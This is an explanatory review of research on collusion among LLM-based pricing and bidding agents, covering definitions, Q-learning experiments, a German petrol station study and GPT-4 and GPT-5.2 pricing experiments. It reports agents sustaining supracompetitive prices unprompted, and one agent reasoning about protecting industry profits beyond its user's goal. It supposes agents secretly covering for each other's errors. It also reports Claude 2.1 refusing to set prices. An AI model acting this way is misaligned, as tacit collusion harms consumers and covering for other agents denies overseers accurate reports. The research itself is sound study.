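# Collusion among AI agents built on large language models: the evidence and its gaps

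## What counts as collusion between AI agents?

Collusion is an arrangement in which firms that would otherwise compete restrain themselves, most often by keeping prices high, and earn more at their customers' expense. Until recently, managers did this themselves through meetings, calls and letters, but firms have begun to hand pricing and bidding to software. Since late 2023, researchers have been running experiments on pricing and bidding agents built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several teams report prices well above the competitive level, sometimes when nobody had asked the agents to cooperate and they had no way to communicate. Whether these results count as collusion depends on the definition, and the teams don't all use the same one.

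### An agent that sets prices

An LLM takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a program in which an LLM repeatedly reads a text description of its situation and chooses an action. If the action is setting a price, the agent can run a firm's pricing.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, built a pricing agent whose design later teams have borrowed from. Once per period, their program sends the model a prompt that first states the goal in everyday language, chiefly to maximise the user's profit in the long run. The prompt then gives the cost of making one unit, some text discouraging prices above a certain ceiling, and a record of every firm's prices and the agent's own sales and profit over the last 100 periods. The model replies with its reasoning, a set of notes to itself and a price. Because the model has no memory of earlier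 calls, the program pastes the notes into the next prompt, which lets the agent carry a plan from one period to the next.

The agent never sees the demand curve, and its prompt contains no pricing rule and no hint that the rival is also a machine.

The self-taught pricing programs that economists studied earlier typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods of trial and error. An LLM is already trained, so a firm could use one to set prices the day someone writes the prompt. Fish and colleagues report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. This is evidence that firms are buying the technology, but not that rival agents are already competing in the same market.

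### The market inside the experiments

Most of the pricing experiments use a simple simulated market that economists call a repeated Bertrand game, in which firms compete by setting prices over many rounds and see what the others charged after each round. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used this game to study Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error a value for each action in each situation. Fish and colleagues later put LLM agents into the same market.

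Suppose there are two firms. Buyers divide themselves between firm 1, firm 2 and buying nothing, according to the logit formula:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here *q* is the share of buyers that firm *i* wins, *p* is its price and *a* is the quality of the products. The outside option, *a*₀, measures how attractive it is to buy nothing. The differentiation parameter, μ, measures how different the two products seem to buyers: when it is close to zero they are near-perfect substitutes, and a tiny price cut takes almost the whole market. With unit cost *c*, firm *i* earns

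$$\pi_i = (p_i - c)\,q_i$$

in each period. The standard parameters are quality 2, cost 1, differentiation 0.25 and outside option 0. (Fish and colleagues also multiply quantities by 100 and vary the currency unit, so that the numbers look natural in a prompt. Neither changes the economics.)

These experiments have two benchmark prices. The first is the Nash price, at which no firm could earn more in a single period by changing its own price alone. A firm that raises its price earns more on each sale but makes fewer sales. In the logit model, these two effects balance when the firm's margin, *p* − *c*, equals μ/(1 − *q*). If both firms charge 1.473, each wins 47.1 percent of buyers, so μ/(1 − *q*) is 0.25/0.529, or 0.473, which equals the margin. The Nash price is therefore 1.473, and it serves as the competitive benchmark.

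The monopoly price maximises the two firms' joint profit, as if one owner controlled both. That owner loses profit when a customer buys neither product, but not when a customer switches from one to the other, so the monopoly price satisfies *p* − *c* = μ/(1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂). At a price of 1.925, each product wins 36.5 percent of customers and 27.0 percent buy nothing. The right-hand side is then 0.25/0.270, or about 0.925, which equals the markup over the cost of 1.

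If one firm stays at 1.925, the other earns the most from undercutting it for one period by charging 1.662. This price again comes from the single-firm condition.

| Situation | Price | Share of buyers | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms at the Nash price | 1.473 | 47.1% | 0.2229 |
| Both firms at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 36.5% | 0.3375 |
| Best cut against a rival at the monopoly price | 1.662 | 62.2% | 0.4117 |
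| The rival that stayed at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 21.7% | 0.2008 |

The last row shows that a firm that keeps its price high on its own earns less than it would have under ordinary competition.

Researchers usually compress a result into a profit index, which Calvano and colleagues call the average profit gain:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}$$

where the bar marks the average profit per firm that the experiment produced, and *N* and *M* stand for Nash and monopoly. The index is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 at full monopoly profit. Some papers report the same ratio for prices, and the two can differ a good deal. If both firms charge 1.70, the price is halfway between the benchmarks, but each firm earns 0.304, which gives a profit index of 0.71. If both charge 2.50, customers are paying far more than a monopolist would ask and so many of them leave that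 the profit index is −0.55. A low profit index does not by itself mean low prices.

### Why a firm might not undercut

When all firms charge the monopoly price, any one of them could immediately raise its profit from 0.3375 to 0.4117 by cutting its own price. The firms therefore need a reason to keep their prices high, and the usual one in economics is the threat of retaliation.

The simplest such threat is the grim trigger. Each firm charges 1.925 as long as everyone has always done so, and after any cut it charges the Nash price for ever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight that a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. A firm that keeps to the high price earns π^M in every period, worth π^M/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that cuts earns 0.4117 once (call it π^D) and the Nash profit ever after, worth π^D + δπ^N/(1 − δ). Cutting does not pay if

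$$\delta \;\geq\; \frac{\pi^{D}-\pi^{M}}{\pi^{D}-\pi^{N}} = \frac{0.4117-0.3375}{0.4117-0.2229} = \frac{0.0742}{0.1888} \approx 0.39$$

Calvano and colleagues likewise put the threshold for this game at about 40 percent. They set δ at 0.95 in their baseline, and at that level of patience a firm that cuts its price gains 0.074 today and loses about 2.18 in later profit, nearly thirty times as much. Retaliation does not have to be permanent to deter a cut. Once δ passes about 0.65, a single period at the Nash price followed by a return to 1.925 is enough. The threat is also believable, because a firm's best response to a rival charging the Nash price is to charge it too.

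This shows only that high prices can hold. Two patient firms that charge 1.473 forever are also in equilibrium, and the theory does not predict which outcome will occur, which is one reason to run experiments. The calculation also applies only loosely to LLM agents. For example, an agent whose prompt mentions only profit "in the long run" has no stated discount factor.

### Three definitions

Suppose two LLM agents, running rival firms, have both charged 1.92 for two hundred periods. Are they colluding?

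The loosest definition in use comes from Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn, who offered it in 2024 with some reluctance because they thought it too early for a precise one. They speak of algorithmic collusion when "supracompetitive outcomes are produced by learning algorithms without human design to produce those outcomes", where supracompetitive means above the Nash level. Fish and colleagues quote and adopt this wording. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, a paper on simpler learning algorithms, also adopts it but adds the conditions that the outcome should persist and that the algorithms should be relevant to real markets. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) uses the term in much the same way.

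The outcome definition is practical because a researcher needs only the prices and the benchmarks to apply it. However, if two managers write "hold the price at 1.92" into their agents' prompts, the result falls outside the definition because humans designed it, even though a competition authority would find that case much easier than one the definition covers. It is also debatable whether an LLM is a "learning algorithm" in the intended sense, since its internal parameters do not change while it is setting prices and it adapts only through the price history and its own notes.

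The larger problem is that the outcome definition also counts agents as colluding when they merely set prices badly. An agent may charge 1.92 because it misjudges how buyers respond to price, or because it is repeating the number in yesterday's notes.

Harrington (2019), who later put his name to the outcome definition, defines collusion more narrowly in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*. In his account, firms collude when each follows a strategy that rewards rivals for keeping to the high price and punishes them for departing from it. Such strategies produce high prices, but high prices can also have other causes. His example is a government that sets a minimum price above the competitive level after a firm lobbies for it. Customers pay more, but the firms in the market have not colluded.

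Under the strategy definition, two hundred periods at a price of 1.92 are not enough to establish collusion. It also depends on what the second agent would do if the first cut its price to 1.66. If the second would respond with cuts deep or long enough to make the first agent's cut unprofitable, the two are colluding. If it would stay at 1.92, they are not colluding, and the first agent is mistakenly settling for 0.34 when it could earn 0.41 in every period. Calvano and colleagues agree with Harrington, sensibly, because firms would soon drop software that fails so badly, so it is unlikely to concern a competition authority for long. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, add that the two cases call for different remedies. They do not require the punishment to arise in any particular way. An agent that mechanically copies its rival's last price can enforce a cartel, provided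 that the copying makes cuts unprofitable.

The strategy definition is much harder to apply, because agents never carry out a threat that works. When two agents both keep their price at 1.92, researchers can't see how either would respond to a price cut unless they force one.

A *collusive outcome* is prices or profits above the competitive level, whatever produced them. *Enforced collusion* is a collusive outcome that lasts because rivals would punish a firm that undercut them. A customer who pays 1.92 loses the same amount in both cases, which is the best argument for caring about outcomes. But saying that agents "collude" normally implies that they would punish undercutting, and evidence about prices alone cannot establish that.

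The third definition comes from AI safety research. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) defines collusion as "secretive cooperation that harms another party". The study uses an auction in which five sellers and five buyers, all LLM agents, post offers over 30 rounds. Each seller values one lot of metal at 80 dollars and each buyer values it at 100, so the competitive price is 90. To detect collusion, the researchers look for coordination among the sellers and prices above 90. Sellers may coordinate overtly, by telling each other that they will cooperate, or through signals, such as lowering an asking price by one cent to show willingness. A second language model reads each seller's written reasoning and scores it for signs of coordination.

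Harrington requires evidence of punishment, whereas Agrawal and colleagues require evidence of something like intent. Our two agents at 1.92 would qualify if their reasoning showed that each was trying to cooperate with the other, but not if each had simply settled on a number. The definition also covers much more than prices. It includes agents that divide customers among themselves, and it would include two agents that secretly cover for each other's errors when a person has asked each to check the other's work, even though that case has no market and no Nash price. The word "secretive" is the weak part of the definition, because prices in these experiments are public, and when agents coordinate through prices alone, only the reason for those prices is hidden.

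### Why somebody has to be harmed

Harrington illustrates collusion with a game in which two firms each choose a low or a high price. If both choose low, they earn 2 each, and if both choose high, they earn 4 each. If only one chooses low, it earns 6 and its rival earns 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two parties who would both gain from cooperating but are each tempted not to. Most accounts of the dilemma treat cooperation as the desirable outcome. Here it is undesirable because customers, who are not part of the game, pay for the firms' increase from 2 to 4.

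In the logit market, buyers lose more than the firms gain when both firms move from the Nash price to the monopoly price. The share of buyers who go without rises from 6 to 27 percent. Together, the firms gain about 0.23 per potential buyer, while the standard measure of consumer surplus for this model (what buyers would have been willing to pay, less what they do pay) falls by about 0.39.

Collusion requires cooperation that leaves someone outside it worse off than under the competitive benchmark. Without that harm, there is nothing to object to. Two agents that learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with no one else affected benefit everyone involved, as do two delivery agents that agree to stop blocking each other's lorries. Such experiments can show that LLM agents are able to cooperate, perhaps without being told to, but they are not evidence of collusion. Harm without cooperation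 is not collusion either, since ordinary competition routinely harms people, including the firm that loses a sale.

### What the law forbids

Collusion is explicit when the participants agree on it in messages to each other. It is tacit when they reach it without any agreement or message, by observing and responding to each other's actions. Two agents that settle on a price of 1.92 by watching each other's prices have colluded tacitly, if they have colluded at all. Economists see this as a difference in method, since customers pay the same either way, but the distinction usually decides a legal case.

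Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, which US courts have interpreted as requiring an agreement. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by their associations and "concerted practices". As Harrington reads the American cases, an agreement requires a "meeting of minds", and plaintiffs almost never prove one without evidence that the firms communicated. In his account, communication leads to collusion, which leads to high prices, but only the communication is illegal.

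Lawyers call it conscious parallelism when firms raise prices together because each expects the others to follow. The US Supreme Court has described this as not in itself unlawful. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, wrote in 1988 that such pricing is undesirable but that a workable remedy is nearly impossible to devise, since a court can hardly order a firm to set its prices without considering how its competitors will react. Tacit understandings are also hard to prove. When two petrol stations raise their prices on the same day, the cause may be a tacit understanding or the price of crude oil, and a judge cannot directly observe what the managers were thinking.

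Autonomous pricing agents fit badly into this scheme. Harrington imagines two managers who each buy pricing software without knowing that the other has done so or foreseeing that prices will rise. The managers don't communicate and have no meeting of minds. Harrington doubts that a court would accept that software understands anything, let alone that two programs share an understanding, so he concludes that the firms have probably broken no law. The US Department of Justice took a similar position in 2017, writing that independent adoption of the same or similar pricing algorithms was unlikely to lead to liability. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, finds a corresponding gap in Article 101, since self-learning software may coordinate prices without human input or any explicit agreement.

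Some lawyers disagree, arguing that software is always the work of programmers who could have built compliance into it. Harrington replies that compliance under current law means not communicating, so a program that only watches prices already complies. American officials have since begun to sound stricter. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said in 2026, in remarks that Fish and colleagues quote, that "The model did it" is not compliance. He was warning companies about how prosecutors may treat them, but his remark does not change what counts as an agreement.

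Unlike older pricing software, LLM agents can write to each other in plain English. Harrington assumes agents that see only ordinary market data, and he accepts that it would be unlawful for programs to coordinate through messages unrelated to competition. Explicit collusion between LLM agents would therefore involve the communication that tacit collusion lacks, but it would still be unclear whether owners who knew nothing of the messages had agreed to anything.

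For tacit collusion, Harrington proposes a different rule that would prohibit certain pricing algorithms outright. He argues that investigators can in principle observe a program's strategy, unlike a manager's, by reading its code or by feeding it price histories and recording what it charges. An LLM agent's code would reveal very little. Feeding it price histories could still work, but the wording of the prompt affects the price, so investigators would have to test the model with the exact instructions the firm gave it.

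## What did earlier work on reinforcement learning establish?

Economists were testing pricing software for collusion well before LLMs could set prices. Their programs used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that earned high rewards. Most of these studies use Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989 for problems with a single decision-maker. The studies show that simple programs can reach high prices without communicating. Economists still disagree about whether those programs collude.

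### How a Q-learner sets a price

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a row for each situation it can recognise and a column for each action. The cell for situation *s* and action *a* holds Q(*s*, *a*), the agent's estimate of the total discounted profit it will earn by taking that action now and choosing as well as it can afterwards. In the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, the situation consists only of the prices that the two firms charged last period. The agents choose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, a range that starts just below the Nash price and ends just above the monopoly price. Each agent's table therefore has 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

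After each period, the agent updates the one cell it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here π is the profit it has just earned, *s*′ is the new situation and δ is the discount factor. The learning rate, α, sets how far each new experience moves the old estimate.

Suppose both firms charged 1.93 last period, and firm 1 now tries 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.93. Firm 1 earns about 0.41, rather than the 0.34 it would have earned at the old price. Say the cell for this move held 6.50, and the best cell in the new situation holds 6.20. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the new value is 0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.41 + 0.95 × 6.20), or 6.47. The cut raised firm 1's immediate profit, but its value fell because it led to a worse situation. If the rival tends to answer cuts with a price war, repeated updates gradually lower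 the value of the cut to reflect the losses from the war. A Q-learner can therefore learn to avoid undercutting without any concept of a threat.

An agent that always chose the best-looking price would learn nothing about the other prices. Each agent therefore picks a price at random with probability ε, which shrinks over time as *e*^(−βt). Calvano and colleagues look most closely at the case where β is 0.000004. In that case, an agent still prices at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, and about 2 percent of the time after a million.

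A pair of agents counts as having converged when neither agent's preferred price has changed, in any of the 225 situations, for 100,000 periods in a row. Q-learning reliably finds the best policy in an environment that stays the same, but here each agent's environment includes a rival that is also learning, so no theorem guarantees convergence. Nearly every session still converged, after between 400,000 and several million periods.

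### High prices and a forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, with 1,000 sessions for each. The average profit index ended between 0.70 and 0.90 across the whole range. At their main setting it was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

These numbers could still reflect poor learning rather than collusion. Waltman and Kaymak had the same problem in 2008 with Q-learners in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce. Their agents restricted output, but agents with no memory and no concern for the future, which have no reason to collude, restricted it even more.

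So Calvano and colleagues took away the conditions that collusion needs. Agents without memory, which cannot punish a price cut, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. Impatient agents, which have little reason to fear punishment, also earned much less. At a discount factor of 0.35 the index was down to 0.16, and rounding the Nash price up to the next available price already accounts for about 0.12. (Below 0.35 the index crept up again, which theory does not predict.)

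Once a pair of agents had converged, the researchers forced one to cut its price to whatever level would earn it the most in that single period, then handed control back to it and watched what both agents did. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 on average, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices usually returned to the old level within five to seven periods. The agent that had cut its price lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

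After a small price cut, both prices fell further before they recovered. Calvano and colleagues argue that a price war would produce this pattern, but a gradual return to the earlier prices would not.

### Genuine or spurious?

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes attributed the high prices to the update rule. A Q-learner revises only the cell it has just used, which researchers call asynchronous updating. If it tries 1.50 when its rival's price is also low, for example, it earns little, lowers its estimate of that price's value and rarely tries it again, so it doesn't learn what 1.50 would have earned against a rival at 1.90. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that the agents in these simulations had no memory of past prices, so punishment cannot explain the result. When Asker and colleagues instead updated every cell with the profit that each price would have earned,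 short-sighted agents priced competitively.

According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin (2023) similarly attribute seemingly collusive prices to imperfect exploration rather than to sophisticated algorithms. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* also cites work in which Q-learners that explored enough showed no collusion. This seems to conflict with Calvano and colleagues' finding that profits tended to be highest when agents explored a lot and learned slowly, although exploration in their design always fades out eventually.

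Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*. They call collusion genuine when it meets Harrington's definition, and spurious when the agents have merely failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable. They argue that the agents of Asker and colleagues explored mechanically, and that asynchronous learners do acquire genuinely collusive strategies if they explore at random. One mechanical method is to fill the table with initial values that are far too high, so that each price an agent tries earns less than the table predicts and the agent moves on to another. The 2020 paper had included a run of this kind, with random exploration switched off, in which the agents colluded almost perfectly, but that result looks spurious by the later distinction.

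The case for genuine collusion therefore rests heavily on the forced price cut, a test that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) challenged in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market and reproduced the pattern. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92 percent. They then switched learning off and ran further tests on the same agents.

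In one test, researchers forced an agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its price to about 1.51, just as it did after an undercut. A cartel would not normally punish a member for charging more, but Epivent and Lambin, who had found the same behavior earlier, note that such a rule can be part of an equilibrium.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also traced where prices went from each of the 225 situations. In 914 pairs, every situation led back to the same prices or the same cycle, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 92 percent of their sessions and interpreted it as cooperation that restarts reliably. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the tables with random numbers, prices still returned in 70 percent of trials, though more slowly. A return to high prices is therefore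 weak evidence of punishment. The extra dip after a small cut is also weaker evidence than it seemed, because with an arbitrary table prices can go almost anywhere on the way back.

The most damaging test examined whether agents could earn more by abandoning their learned strategies. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held each partner's strategy fixed and calculated the best possible plan against it, which could include several price cuts timed around the partner's reactions. On average, this plan earned 17.5 percent more than the learned strategy. At least one agent could gain by switching in all but one of the 1,024 pairs.

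Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, reported that about half of their pairs were in equilibrium along the path they followed, and that agents gave up only 0.2 percent of profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reconcile the two findings by reading the earlier calculation as a check on one-step price changes. But the 2020 paper describes it as a comparison with the best response to the rival's strategy, so this explanation is not settled. Training explains some of the difference. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained a small sample of five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4 percent.

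These Q-learners punish a simple one-period price cut but are vulnerable to a cleverer plan. Tran and Yu also found punishment in a separate test, where the rival responded to a forced price cut with one 1.3 times as large and the deviation lost money. It seems fair to call this punishment enforcement, but only against naive undercutting.

### Would it happen outside the laboratory?

The behavior that agents learn works mainly with the partner they trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired agents from different sessions, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. The new pairs recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time, but only because they were still learning. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different sessions with learning switched off, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

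That dependence is central to the scepticism of den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, who saw "no immediate reason for alarm" when they first circulated *Artificial Collusion* in 2022. In the journal version, they accept that Q-learners can reach collusive equilibria, but only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm. The competitors must also commit to the same algorithm, with the same settings and the same list of prices, and start it at the same moment. Den Boer and colleagues argue that firms would need something like an explicit cartel agreement to arrange all this, which competition law already forbids.

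Calvano and colleagues showed that firms need not be identical to collude. When one firm's unit cost was a quarter of the other's, the profit index was still 0.71. But they named competition between different kinds of algorithm as an open question, which is the more serious gap.

Limiting agents to a few prices also seems to make collusion easier. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) had Q-learners take turns setting prices and found collusive equilibria when there were few prices. With more prices, the agents' prices increasingly moved in cycles that stayed above the competitive level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held training time fixed and found that the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200. Calvano and colleagues trained their agents until they converged and still found a profit index of 0.70 with 100 prices, so the price index probably fell partly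 because the agents had too little training for a larger Q-table.

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, so experience with one price also changes the estimates for similar prices. This could make learning much faster. Calvano and colleagues avoided deep learning because it requires many design choices with no clear economic meaning. Results from table-based agents may not hold for deep-learning agents, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso leave open whether the latter would acquire real punishment strategies.

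### The same method in a trading market

Fish and colleagues cite Dou, Goldstein and Ji as showing that speculators who use Q-learning trading algorithms can sustain supracompetitive profits.

Tran and Yu ran Q-learners in a market where, each period, two informed traders learn an asset's true value and decide how aggressively to trade on it, while other traders place random orders. Heavy trading moves the price against both informed traders, so a cartel would trade less than competitors. Each informed trader orders 0.71 units per unit of value in the competitive equilibrium and 0.53 in a cartel, where profits are one-eighth higher.

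The Q-learners traded at a level 86 percent of the way from competitive to cartel trading, which resembles collusion, but they did not punish deviations. When Tran and Yu forced one trader to order more, the other did not react, and the deviation was profitable. Learners that optimized only for the current period, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, traded even less.

Dou and colleagues attribute this to what they call over-pruning bias. An aggressive order sometimes loses money only because the random orders in that period were unfavorable. The agent then lowers its estimate of the value of aggressive trading, stops trying it and never learns that the loss was bad luck. Tran and Yu found that the bias disappeared when the agents updated the value of actions they had not taken, the remedy Asker and colleagues had used in pricing. The critics' diagnosis therefore fits this market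 well, even though Q-learners respond to price cuts in the pricing game.

### What happened at German petrol stations

The field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), which studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use it, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to crude oil prices and local weather. In a shorter article, Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain that the team counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017.

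Stations that buy pricing software may differ from those that don't, and could have raised their margins without it. To account for this, the team predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted it, on the assumption that head offices help to pay for new technology.

Adopting the software raised margins by roughly 15 percent, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and were then almost 40 percent higher than in markets where none had. This pattern suggests that competition weakened, because software that only improved demand forecasts should also have helped stations with no competitors.

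In markets where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately, while their response to price rises did not change. Software that had learned to punish price cuts could produce this pattern, but so could a price-matching rule written by a programmer, so the pattern does not show that the software learned to collude. The researchers never saw the software and don't know whether neighbouring stations bought the same product. Harrington (2024) notes that one supplier, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. If competing stations used it, the common supplier could have softened competition without separate programs learning to cooperate. The link to the laboratory work is also unclear, because *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing.

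### Why firms might avoid Q-learning

Slow learning is one obstacle to this kind of collusion in real markets. At a middling learning rate and exploration speed, Calvano and colleagues' agents needed 850,000 periods on average to converge. If a period lasts five minutes, that is about eight years, and the agents would spend much of that time charging real customers random prices. In financial markets, millions of periods can pass within days. Elsewhere, a firm could train its agent in a simulator, but an agent that has learned to coordinate with a simulated rival must largely start again with a real one.

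A Q-learner may also be easy to exploit. Fish and colleagues list this as a barrier to adoption, although the evidence is less consistent than the evidence on speed. Calvano and colleagues saw little scope for exploiting an agent that had finished learning, but left open what a rival could do before then. The 17.5 percent gain that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated suggests that Q-learners can be exploited, as does *Artificial Collusion*, in which Q-learning lost to the first alternative pricing rule.

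The share of pricing jobs that involve AI has nevertheless risen more than tenfold since 2010. Fish and colleagues cite this rise and infer that firms are using algorithms without these drawbacks. LLMs are an obvious candidate because they come already trained and perform reasonably well in many unfamiliar settings. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, likewise attribute the practical interest in LLMs to the difficulty of scaling up reinforcement learning.

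## Do language-model agents keep prices high without communicating?

LLM agents can reach high prices within 300 periods in the market where Q-learners needed hundreds of thousands. Fish and colleagues first reported this in January 2024 and have extended their paper since, most recently in August 2026. Their agents can't send each other messages and see only each other's past prices. The companies that run the models also leave the agents' queries out of later training, so the agents can't communicate through training data either.

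### One period of the experiment

Fish and colleagues first tested whether models could set a sensible price without a competitor. They placed each of five models available in 2023 alone in a market for three runs of 300 periods. GPT-4 settled close to the monopoly price in all three runs, and no other model did so in any run. Claude 2.1 dropped out of two runs by refusing to set prices, once citing the risk of taking advantage of consumers. The test matters because an agent that cannot find the best price on its own might overcharge by mistake. Passing it only partly rules out such mistakes, since pricing against a rival is harder.

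The agent keeps notes to itself in two files, one for plans and one for insights. With both files, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs. When the researchers wiped both between periods, it found that price in only 6 runs. Wiping just one made almost no difference.

An appendix to the paper reproduces the prompt that one agent received in period 10 of a two-firm market, with instructions slightly different from those in the main experiment. The unit cost is $1, and the prompt gives $4.51 as the most any customer would pay, which is about 2.34 times the monopoly price.

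According to the market record in the prompt, the agent charged 1.50 in period 1 and its rival charged 3.75. The prices then converged, and by period 9 both firms were charging 1.80. The agent sold 40.83 units and earned 32.66. On this scale, each firm earns 22.29 at the Nash price and 33.75 at the monopoly price, so the pair came close to monopoly profits in nine periods. The agent could still have earned more by undercutting, since the logit formula gives a best one-period price of about 1.61 against a rival at 1.80, with a profit of 36.4.

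The agent did not follow its plans. In period 9 it wrote that it would stay $0.25 to $0.50 below its competitor, whose last price was $1.85, but it charged $1.80, only $0.05 less.

Whatever the agent writes in its two files replaces the old contents, so an earlier idea stays in them only if the agent copies it. If a reply does not fit the template, the program prompts the agent again, up to ten times. Both agents reply before either sees the other's new price. The program then calculates sales and profits, adds them to the record and starts the next period.

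### Two prompts that differ by a few phrases

The main experiment compares two prompts. Both tell the agent to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore many pricing strategies. The first, called the *profit prompt* here and P1 by Fish and colleagues, also warns that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, the *volume prompt* (P2), suggests risky or aggressive options for gathering data and includes the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". It also tells the agent to settle on a strategy only once it is confident that nothing else would earn more. Neither prompt mentions cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

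In December 2023 and January 2024, the researchers ran 21 two-firm markets of 300 periods with each prompt and averaged the results over the last 50 periods. GPT-4 agents with the volume prompt charged 1.689 on average, roughly halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices. Each firm earned about 28.6 per period, which gives a profit index of 0.55. The profit prompt led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level.

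The volume prompt states that pricing below a competitor typically sells more, which the profit prompt leaves out. Asker and colleagues had shown that giving Q-learners such information about demand can change the outcome. To test whether the model already had this information, Fish and colleagues asked new agents whether undercutting a competitor typically sells more. Agents with either prompt answered yes in all 20 trials. The volume prompt therefore gave the model no new information, although it may have made the fact more prominent when the model chose a price. The experiment can't show which phrase made the difference, because the prompts differ in several.

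A firm could write the profit prompt in good faith, since it only tells the model to pursue what any owner wants. Asking the model whether it would collude would not warn the firm either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead them into collusion with other sellers, the reply was that it would not.

### What newer models do

The GPT-4 results describe a model from 2023 that a firm would be unlikely to choose today. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, at its "high" reasoning setting. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 (median 1.72) and the average profit was 27.19 (median 29.19), for a profit index of about 0.43. GPT-5.2 also priced well above the competitive level, but its profits were further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's had been with the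 same prompt.

If both firms had charged 1.79 in every run, each would have earned about 32.5, not 27.2, so either prices varied widely from run to run or the two firms in a market often charged different prices. Some of the high average price may therefore reflect overpricing that earned neither firm anything. Fish and colleagues did not report GPT-5.2's behaviour with the volume prompt. In a follow-up paper, they found that Anthropic's and Google's models also tended to charge supracompetitive prices, though the strength of this tendency varied.

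An independent replication makes the evidence less uniform. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with the original prompts, market and number of runs, but used DeepSeek-V3.1 because GPT-4 was too expensive and DeepSeek-V3.1 had produced usable prices in the one-firm test. The profit prompt again led to higher prices and profits than the volume prompt, and the difference was highly significant. With the profit prompt, 16 of the 21 markets ended above the Nash price, but only one above the monopoly price.

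With the volume prompt, the average price fell below the Nash level, and only 6 of the 21 markets ended above it. Fish and colleagues had found supracompetitive prices with both prompts. That result has not held up in a second model, though their finding that small changes in wording affect prices has.

### What the agents write about price wars

The agents write down their plans, so researchers can look for reasons behind the prices, which they could not do with Q-learners. Fish and colleagues split all the plans from the GPT-4 experiment into 88,419 sentences, and only 239 of them, about one in 370, mentioned a price war.

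An agent that mentions a price war may be planning to avoid one or to start one. To sort the sentences, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared each sentence with examples such as "Avoid a price war" and "Start a price war", and 221 of the 239 sentences were closer to the examples about avoiding one. About 60 percent of these were from agents with the profit prompt. The classifier sorted all 14 test sentences correctly, but this is weak validation because eight of them were the examples that defined the two categories.

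Some of the sentences the agents wrote go beyond their instructions. One agent planned to avoid deep price cuts because they "could spark price wars and potentially hurt industry profits", although its instructions were to maximise one user's profit, not the industry's.

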